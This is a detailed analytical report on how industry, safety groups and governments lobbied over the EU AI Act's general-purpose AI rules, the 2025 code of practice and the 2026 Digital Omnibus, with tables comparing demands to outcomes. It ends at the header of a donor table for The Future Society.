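The Commission's April 2021 draft regulated AI by use. A system for sorting job applicants was high-risk because of its purpose. A model that could write poems, answer questions and also sort job applicants had no single purpose, so the draft didn't regulate the model itself. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes in which the Commission said it needed no definition of these systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

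This mattered most when one company built a product on another's model. If a small firm turned OpenAI's model into a recruitment tool, the firm, not OpenAI, would have had to meet the high-risk duties. The safety groups wanted the model's developer to share those duties, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on whoever chose the risky use.

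The Council's Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, but it mostly confirmed that these systems were exempt unless someone gave them a regulated use. The French presidency proposed real duties in 2022. The Council's position, agreed in December 2022, left the Commission to decide later which high-risk rules should apply.

ChatGPT had come out a few days earlier. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). By June, Parliament had settled on a milder plan with separate duties for "foundation models", whose providers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The three institutions then began negotiating the final text.

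### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) dates from 4 August 2021, three months before general-purpose AI entered the Council's text. By March 2022 the institute had drafted its own legal articles in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). The articles would have covered general-purpose AI by default and required providers to assess foreseeable misuse, meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, and have an approved outside body check their systems before release. The institute also wanted EU whistleblower protection for AI developers. That May, it repeated the articles on general-purpose AI in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

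For the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, added three main demands:

- Providers should run "know-your-customer" checks, which means finding out what their customers do with a model and cutting off access if the use is dangerous.
- The EU should set up an independent AI Office.
- The negotiators should delete a Council clause that let providers escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in a model's instructions.

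Others made similar demands to the institute's, so a match between the final Act and one of those demands doesn't prove that the institute caused it. The Mozilla Foundation published a brief by AI researchers, with 57 signatories, that also asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI and its original developers. Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, had suggested a version of the institute's first article in an early draft opinion. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, feared that its members would carry the whole burden if the original developers weren't regulated.

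### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for

In 2022 the large developers opposed almost any duties on the models themselves. In a paper of 11 July, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the proposed rules would be difficult or impossible to meet. That autumn, Microsoft wrote to the Council's Czech presidency that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI, arguing that a developer can't comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing how a tool will be used.

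OpenAI first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page white paper in September. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation. OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself, opposed an amendment that would have made AI high-risk if its output could pass as human-made, and asked for exemptions for minor tasks such as drafting job descriptions.

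Parliament's June 2023 text largely matched OpenAI's position on these points, and the final Act does too. Perrigo reasonably calls the lobbying an apparent success, but Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, so OpenAI's own contribution is unclear. OpenAI said it had sent the paper at policymakers' request. It also told Perrigo that it supported the separate category for foundation models.

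After Parliament's vote, the companies tried to narrow the new duties. In September 2023 Google wrote to member states that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table that set out the three institutions' texts and replaced the negotiators' column for agreed wording with one titled "Meta's suggestion". All three companies opposed making developers disclose copyrighted training material.

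Microsoft seems to have known early that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models. The press reported this on 17 October 2023, but in a paper dated 13 October, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft had already asked negotiators to regulate only "the most capable category of models". Google took a different position, asking them a few days later to reject the tier altogether.

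### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

The strongest pressure in late 2023 came through two small European companies. One was Mistral AI, which was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its adviser and main lobbyist was the former minister Cédric O. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the French authority for transparency in public life had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues. O had called for more regulation as a minister in 2022, but in 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

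President Macron also invited Mistral AI and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that something he had said one week appeared the next week in an announcement from the highest level of the state.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the German cabinet's summer retreat. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the EU should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took up the same argument.

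In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct and "model cards", short documents in which a developer describes its model. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three countries' opposition. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies could ignore a voluntary code, and that model cards were already common and relied on the developers' own assessments.

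The institute also signed an open letter published by the campaign group Avaaz and supported by nearly 240,000 people. The letter asked negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient regulation for general-purpose models and to keep compulsory fundamental-rights assessments for high-risk uses. Corporate Europe Observatory signed the letter too, although it had complained that talk of existential risk helped Big Tech by distracting from present harms.

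France and Germany both wanted a European AI industry, so they had their own reasons to listen to the two companies, and it is hard to say how much the lobbying changed. But neither company was among the large spenders, so nobody could have predicted their role from declared budgets.

The larger companies may have benefited with little effort of their own. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end, and in February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral AI. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral AI had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the two companies coordinated. Mistral AI also had obvious reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

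### The final Act

The institutions reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* divides the duties into two levels. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. For these models, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists cybersecurity and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

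Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the group subject to stricter rules if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The European Commission can also decide to add a model to the group.

| Demand | Made by | Outcome in the 2024 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Future of Life Institute | Won |
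| Outside assessment before release | Future of Life Institute | Lost |
| Know-your-customer checks | Future of Life Institute | Lost |
| Independent AI Office | Future of Life Institute | Partly won: the office is part of the Commission |
| Whistleblower protection | Future of Life Institute | Won |
| No special section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft | Lost |
| No automatic high-risk label | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Won |
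| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Won for risk assessment, lost for documentation and copyright |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly lost: providers publish a summary |
| Regulate applications, not models | Aleph Alpha | Lost |

Industry also won a concession outside the chapter on general-purpose models. Providers may decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, if it meets certain conditions. Over a hundred civil society groups had called this a "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's legal service had criticised an earlier version. Industry did less well on transparency duties. Google and Microsoft had wanted these to cover only images, audio and video, or only deepfakes, but the Act also requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

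Which side won depends on which earlier text is used for comparison. Compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, the safety groups gained a chapter. Compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, industry gained, because the duty to assess risks covers only the most capable models instead of all foundation models. Compared with the French, German and Italian plan of November 2023, the safety groups gained, because the main duties are binding.

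The watchdogs compared the Act with Parliament's text and judged it harshly. On the eve of Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partners wrote that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". This is overstated because every provider has some duties, although open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory also noted that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold. Developers have since used far more computing power, so it now covers many more models.

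The two European companies were content with the final Act. Mistral AI's Arthur Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine". On the other side, the Centre for Future Generations applauded the EU for regulating the models despite strong lobbying. The academic article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* calls the rules a significant shift towards acting before harm occurs, but questions whether the EU can enforce them.

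### How the code of practice was drafted

The Act left much of the detail to the code of practice. Euronews reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, starting in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl from April 2025, describes who got to speak to the experts. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. It invited the developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including all five Big Tech companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral AI was among the Europeans.

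The roughly 350 other organisations, among them charities, academics and smaller businesses, joined large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could speak only if they had a speaking slot, and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Participants told the watchdogs that they never received the promised minutes of the company workshops. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

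Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since the invited developers made up fewer than one in ten of the organisations. But a separate workshop with the drafters gives more influence than a vote on questions in a crowded meeting.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the safety-minded groups taking part, was milder than the watchdogs. He said the process "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. The companies also had to apply the code, so the drafters had good reason to ask them whether it would work. But the process was weaker in one respect, because the other participants couldn't see what the companies had said.

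The investigation relies heavily on interviews with critics, some of them anonymous, and the Commission did not reply to the watchdogs' questions before publication. But two other critics, Nemitz and Oueslati, made a similar complaint about the final months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), they wrote that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies.

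The watchdogs also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to the consultancy Accenture, and all the Big Tech companies were members of the think tank CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

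### What changed between the drafts

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. These threats gave the companies leverage because the code is voluntary. One civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

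The clearest change concerned discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make assessing it optional. The third draft listed it among "other types of risk for potential consideration".

This is good evidence of influence, though the drafters may also have had a legal reason. Article 55 applies to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which may exclude discrimination because much weaker AI can discriminate too. But the definition of these risks also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the Act didn't require the change.

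Copyright caused the hardest fight. The second draft asked companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, while the third asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright was replaced by a request for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would make them prove their own compliance.

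These changes hurt digital-rights groups and authors more than the safety groups. A non-profit representative told the watchdogs that industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The safety groups may have done well partly because the companies fought harder over copyright.

### The final code and its signatories

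The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security asks providers of the most capable models to write down how they will manage severe risks, and to report to the AI Office before releasing a model. They always have to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over AI

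Large-scale discrimination is not on this list, although providers also have to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

The chapter also revives part of the Future of Life Institute's demand for compulsory outside assessment, which the institute had failed to get into the Act. The code asks signatories to let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions could turn out to be wide, and the evaluators can't block a release, a power the institute had wanted them to have.

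| Demand | Made by | Outcome in the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make large-scale discrimination an optional risk | Google, Microsoft | Mostly won |
| Weaker copyright checks | Google, Microsoft | Mostly won by the third draft |
| Keep risks to fundamental rights compulsory | Article 19 and other rights groups | Mostly lost |
| Binding attention to severe risks | AI safety groups | Won for companies that sign |
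| Independent evaluation | Future of Life Institute, originally for the Act | Partly won |

A day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* later named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

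Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The binding rules are the main difference from the plan that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, which would have replaced them with voluntary codes.

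xAI's choice suggests that the chapter on severe risks was not the hardest part for every company to accept. Several large developers had already published safety policies of their own, so the chapter probably asked less of them than it would have in 2021.

### Industry's case

Industry presents its demands as attempts to make the rules workable. In its September position paper, DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, supported the Act's aims but asked for clearer definitions and warned against impractical rules on training data. The warning was reasonable, because the Commission's draft required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors", and hardly any large dataset is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

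Microsoft's argument about purpose was also partly sound. Many high-risk duties, such as human oversight, depend on how a customer uses a system, and the Future of Life Institute itself wanted to leave those to the customer. The two disagreed about the remaining duties. A model's developer can test it for bias, security flaws and dangerous knowledge before anyone chooses a use, but a small firm that rents the model usually can't.

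The competitiveness argument is harder to judge. The 150 companies warned of high compliance costs and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Brakel and Uuk replied that computing power, data and talent would determine where companies develop AI, and that solid rules could help Europeans sell trustworthy products. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had yet applied such rules. Small firms were split. Allied for Startups, a network sponsored by Big Tech companies, opposed the rules, while the European Digital SME Alliance supported them.

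In *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe criticised the code for "major delays and missed deadlines" and for placing a disproportionate burden on AI providers. The complaint about delay is fair, since the code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out about three weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August. Industry also argued that the code went beyond the Act. That argument has some merit on independent evaluation, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't say that an outsider must do it.

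The Commission saw the code differently from CCIA Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen calls it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Influence outside the register

Much of the important lobbying left little or no trace in the Transparency Register. The register did not cover Aleph Alpha's and Mistral AI's contacts with their own governments. Corporate Europe Observatory got the Google, Microsoft and Meta papers of 2023 through information requests to the Swedish government. Germany's lobby register contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper warning that the code's second draft risked "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

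The US government also sent European policymakers informal papers in September 2022 and August 2023. In the second, it suggested that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. In spring 2025, its mission to the EU criticised the code in a letter to the Commission. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that MEPs who had shaped the Act were worried about this combination of company and government pressure. The US papers and letter don't appear in the register either, because governments are exempt.

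Expert roles worked more in the safety groups' favour. The 13 people who led the drafting of the code included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of extreme risks, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which declares only about 1.1 full-time lobbyists. The experts served as independent individuals and had to consider everyone's comments, but leading the drafting gave them far more influence than a few extra meetings would have, and staff and spending figures don't reflect that influence.

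Industry has had such roles too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) says industry dominated the expert group that advised the Commission before the first draft of the Act. Companies also help write the technical standards that will put the high-risk rules into practice. A participant in that work told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants can join a standards body without disclosing their clients.

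The cost of an open letter is a poor measure of its effect. The letter from 150 companies needed little staff time, and its weight came from its signatories, who included the chair of Airbus. The Future of Life Institute's best-known letter, from March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. It appeared in the month when MEPs recorded the most meetings on AI that year, and it drew wide attention to the dangers of the models they were deciding whether to regulate.

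## How far did industry shape the Digital Omnibus?

Industry probably had a lot of influence on the Digital Omnibus that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and less on the AI law that resulted in July 2026. Companies got a long delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, but they failed to get a registration duty abolished, and the duties for general-purpose AI models kept their original dates. The other half of the package, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data, is not yet law.

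### From proposal to law

The Commission published the package on 19 November 2025 as two bills. One amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR and other laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Only the AI bill has passed. Member states agreed their position on the data bill on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament plans to settle its own position in February.

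The AI bill's main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when technical standards or other compliance tools were ready. Once the Commission had confirmed that they were, companies would get six more months for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. If the tools were still missing, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

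The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), drops the trigger and keeps the two end dates, a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

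The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that (€222.75 million) would have come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The final law weakens the duty instead, requiring companies to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level, so the saving will probably be smaller.

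### The matching study

In January 2026, the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with industry's lobby papers. Their report, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), covers eight proposed changes, five to data protection and privacy law and three to the AI Act. For each, it sets the Commission's wording beside quotes from companies and trade associations.

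The study gives no overall score. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) is the source of the usual summary that seven of the eight changes closely match Big Tech's positions. The exception is presumably the change on automated decisions, where the watchdogs say insurers' lobbying seems to have been decisive.

The table shows what happened to the three AI Act items.

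| Item | Lobby demand | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards are published (DigitalEurope) | 6 or 12 months after compliance tools are ready, with end dates | Fixed dates, equal to the Commission's end dates |
| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish (DigitalEurope, DOT Europe) | Abolish | Keep, with a shorter entry |
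| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Allow for all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allow, but only where "strictly necessary" |

Industry's demands on the delay varied. The trade association CCIA wanted at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available, and Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement. For stand-alone systems, the Commission proposed half the time that DigitalEurope had asked for.

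CCIA then changed its position and, Niestadt reports, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These are the dates in the final law, but they were already in the Commission's proposal, and Parliament and the Council also wanted certainty. Two telecoms associations wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place, and SMEunited, which represents small firms, also wanted a link to standards. Neither request succeeded, and under the final law the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

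The closest match between an industry demand and the Commission's text is on registration. The AI Act allows a provider to decide that its system is not high-risk, but the provider must still enter the system in a public EU database. DOT Europe asked for these systems to be exempt, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that contains the requirement.

Parliament and the Council put the duty back, but removed from the database entry the provider's summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of member states where it is on the market. The public will see which exemption a provider has used but not its reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

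The third item concerns sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, wanted to extend this to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and they succeeded. But the final law allows the use only when it is "strictly necessary", where the Commission had written only "necessary". Companies also have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, keep the sensitive data to themselves, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

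The watchdogs' heading for this item, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", is misleading because the exception covers only using such data to detect and correct bias.

### Training AI on personal data

The rules on training are in the data bill. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or "legitimate interest". A company can rely on legitimate interest if its reasons outweigh the harm to the people concerned, and those people can object.

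CCIA and DigitalEurope asked the EU to confirm that legitimate interest covers AI development. The Commission proposed an article that does this, and the Council's position keeps the idea. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many AI providers already rely on legitimate interest, although its use for training is legally disputed. The article would therefore do more to settle that dispute in the companies' favour than to change their practices. The privacy group noyb is much more critical and says in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes".

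In a related proposal, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR would often no longer cover data in which a code replaces a person's name. The Council rejected this, at least on paper, by keeping the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But according to Rudl, the Council also wants new rules for such data, to make AI training easier.

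In early 2026, according to Duffy, a group of member states led by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, tried to undo the worst of the Commission's proposals. The Council restored many of them under the Irish presidency that followed, with German support.

### Access to the Commission and Parliament

The Commission's digital department held five "reality check" workshops in September 2025 to prepare the package. Of 138 reported attendees, 114 (83%) were companies and 9 (7%) were civil society organisations. These figures call for some caution, because Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the attendee lists in October, but the published correspondence doesn't include a count. The Commission extended its deadline for replying to 27 November, eight days after the package came out, though it replied after he complained.

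The final law cites "consultations of stakeholders" as one reason for the changes. It makes sense to ask companies which rules are hard to follow, since they have to follow them, but they have little reason to mention a rule's benefits. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". An assessment would have set out the alternatives and the evidence for each, which would help to show why the Commission chose these changes.

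The watchdogs found that Meta met far-right MEPs 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with once in the previous term. It met four of them in the week of 8 December 2025, and the Digital Omnibus came up in most of those meetings. Google attended a dinner hosted by six French far-right MEPs a few days after the package came out.

The rise from 1 to 38 is partly because Parliament extended the publication duty to all members. The 38 meetings are also a fairly small part of Meta's lobbying. Meta had 63 meetings with members of all parties in the first half of 2025. At that rate it would have had about 190 by January 2026, and the far right's share would be about a fifth, which is less than the 27% of seats held by the three groups counted as far right.

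These meetings were with Parliament, so they can't explain much of the Commission's proposal. They could have affected Parliament's vote, and The Good Lobby suspected that Meta was betting on a majority of the centre-right and the far right. But the two lead committees backed their report on the AI bill by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and it would have passed without the far right. The report also restored registration, against the wishes of DigitalEurope and DOT Europe.

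The data bill may be different, because Parliament hasn't voted on it yet. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* says one of the members steering the Digital Omnibus failed to declare her previous work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest.

### Does a match show influence?

A match between a lobby paper and a law shows agreement, not that the lobbyist changed the lawmaker's mind.

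*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), by the political scientist Andreas Dür, discusses three methods. Researchers can compare what each group wanted with what it got, ask the people involved who had influence, or reconstruct a decision step by step from documents and interviews. The January study mostly uses the first method. It is the easiest to apply to many issues, but researchers can't use it to distinguish influence from luck.

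The study also starts from changes the Commission proposed and then looks for similar demands. It therefore leaves out most of the demands that failed, so "seven of eight" is not industry's success rate. Over 700 companies and associations lobby on EU digital policy, and almost any cut to the rules will match a demand from at least one of them. A fairer test would list every demand that each side made before November 2025 and count how many the Commission accepted. Meta's call to pause the whole Act and DigitalEurope's call to abolish all registration of AI systems would then count as failures.

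Even a fair count of industry's wins would need to be compared with how many it would have had without lobbying. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), studied 70 Commission proposals and found that business got its way less often than citizen groups, partly because it was usually resisting change. The Commission itself wanted to cut rules with the Digital Omnibus, so business would have got much of what it wanted even if nobody had lobbied.

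There are at least four other explanations for the Commission's choices.

The official reason is that the technical standards for high-risk AI weren't ready. In EU product law, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Many member states had also not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table of the negotiating texts, shows that the Commission gave this reason in its first draft and that the other institutions kept it.

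Late standards explain the delay well. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes trade unions as well as employers, supported the delay for that reason. But late standards don't explain why the Commission wanted to abolish registration, since a company needs no technical standard to fill in a database entry. There is no evidence here that the companies on the standards committees slowed the work down, though the committees' minutes could show whether they did.

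The 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that excessive regulation can hold EU companies back. The Commission made simplification a priority in February 2025. This focus on competitiveness explains why the Commission wanted to cut rules, but not why it chose the ones in the Digital Omnibus.

Industry also helped make competitiveness a priority. SOMO describes years of campaigning to present regulation as a threat to growth, including a claim by the Center for Data Innovation that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. The Center's affiliate told SOMO that funding from technology companies doesn't determine its conclusions. European leaders had many other reasons to worry about growth, so lobbying probably doesn't explain the whole agenda.

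**Requests from member states.** Poland made digital simplification a priority in June 2025, while it chaired the Council of the EU. On 23 October the European Council, made up of the national leaders, asked the Commission for more "ambitious simplification packages", including a digital one. That request probably came too late to affect the details of the Omnibus, because a draft leaked in early November.

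National governments can also pass on what companies ask of them. In a paper sent to the German government in August 2025, Google asked for changes to the GDPR, and Germany later lobbied to change one of the same articles. In September the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of giving AI "the training data it needs" at an award ceremony for OpenAI's Sam Altman. This doesn't prove that a company wrote Germany's position, but it makes it harder to treat member states' influence as separate from industry's.

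**Pressure from the US government.** The watchdogs say the Trump administration backed industry's campaign for a delay. American pressure probably doesn't explain the whole package, because some of its benefits don't go to large American companies. The law extends several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, and no Big Tech company qualifies. American pressure could still have contributed to the delay, which helps American and European companies alike.

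Dated internal drafts would best separate these explanations. If the Commission's drafts kept the registration duty until DOT Europe's paper arrived, that would be strong evidence of influence. If officials had already removed the duty, the paper did not cause the deletion. Records of conversations with American officials would help test the last explanation.

On the evidence so far, some delay was likely even without lobbying because the standards were late, though industry may have made it longer. Industry influence is more plausible on registration, where the Commission's proposal exactly matched industry's request and the late standards don't explain the change. Registration is also where industry lost most of what the Commission had offered.

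### The replies

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, denied that the EU was giving in to American pressure. In Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*, she says the Commission wants to support start-ups and small firms. Small firms' replies to the consultation only partly support that explanation. According to Niestadt, they asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than legal changes, although SMEunited wanted the duties delayed until standards were available.

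The companies have said little. In *EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre invited those named in the January study to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft didn't reply, and CCIA declined to comment. DigitalEurope and several others rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but mainly those in a separate report on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law.

DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the association has been "leading industry calls for AI Act simplification" since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June, five months before the Commission's proposal. The dates are consistent with industry having had the ideas first. But a trade association has an interest in looking effective to its members, so its statement is good evidence that it lobbied but weaker evidence that the lobbying worked.

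### What the other side kept and lost

Digital-rights groups wanted the EU to leave the AI Act unchanged. Days before the package came out, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed it in a joint letter, as The Record's *Civil society decries digital rights ‘rollback’* reported. People vs Big Tech lists Corporate Europe Observatory among the signatories, so the group was already campaigning against the package when it published its study. But the study links its quotations to the original papers, so readers can check them.

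| Demand from digital-rights, consumer and other public-interest groups | Outcome in the AI law |
| --- | --- |
| Don't reopen the AI Act | Lost |
| Don't delay the high-risk duties | Lost |
| Keep registration | Mostly won |
| Allow sensitive data for bias correction only if strictly necessary | Won |
| Keep companies' duty on AI literacy | Partly won: a weaker duty |

Like the civil society groups, the EU's data protection authorities opposed abolishing registration and called for strict limits on the use of sensitive data. It is therefore as hard to attribute the final text to the civil society letters as it is to attribute the first draft to DOT Europe's paper.

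Parliament and the Council also added a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

Industry also won something new in the negotiations. In March 2026 several business organisations asked for AI in already regulated products to fall under the laws for those products. The final law does this for machinery, and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Manufacturers benefit from this more than Big Tech does. CCIA wanted systems already on the market to have a year's grace period before they had to mark AI-generated content, but those systems got four months.

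AI safety groups are nearly absent from the public debate on the package. Niestadt's survey of opinions, which doesn't claim to be complete, covers industry, consumer groups, doctors, academics and think tanks but no AI safety group. They had less at stake, because the law doesn't change the duties or start dates for general-purpose models. It also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and requires the Commission to give the office enough staff. But it removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act.

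One amendment resembles an old demand by the Future of Life Institute that the original developers of AI share the burden with the firms that build on their work. If a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The new law spells out these duties and adds fines for breaking them. But a provider can still avoid them by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The institute asked negotiators in 2023 to delete a similar exemption.

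## Who pays for the safety groups, and what has the press objected to?

Wealthy people from the technology and cryptocurrency industries provide much of the AI safety groups' money, often through foundations and funds that can hide the original donor. Journalists and the critics they quote have made four main objections: the money is foreign, some donors have invested in AI companies, the groups draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, and the groups share a network with officials. The donors' investments are the best documented of these, and the links with Brussels officials are the least well documented.

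### The Future Society's donors

The Future Society's register entry for 2023, as LobbyFacts copied it, names the sources of about 96% of the group's budget.

| Donor | Amount | Share of budget | Type of donor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
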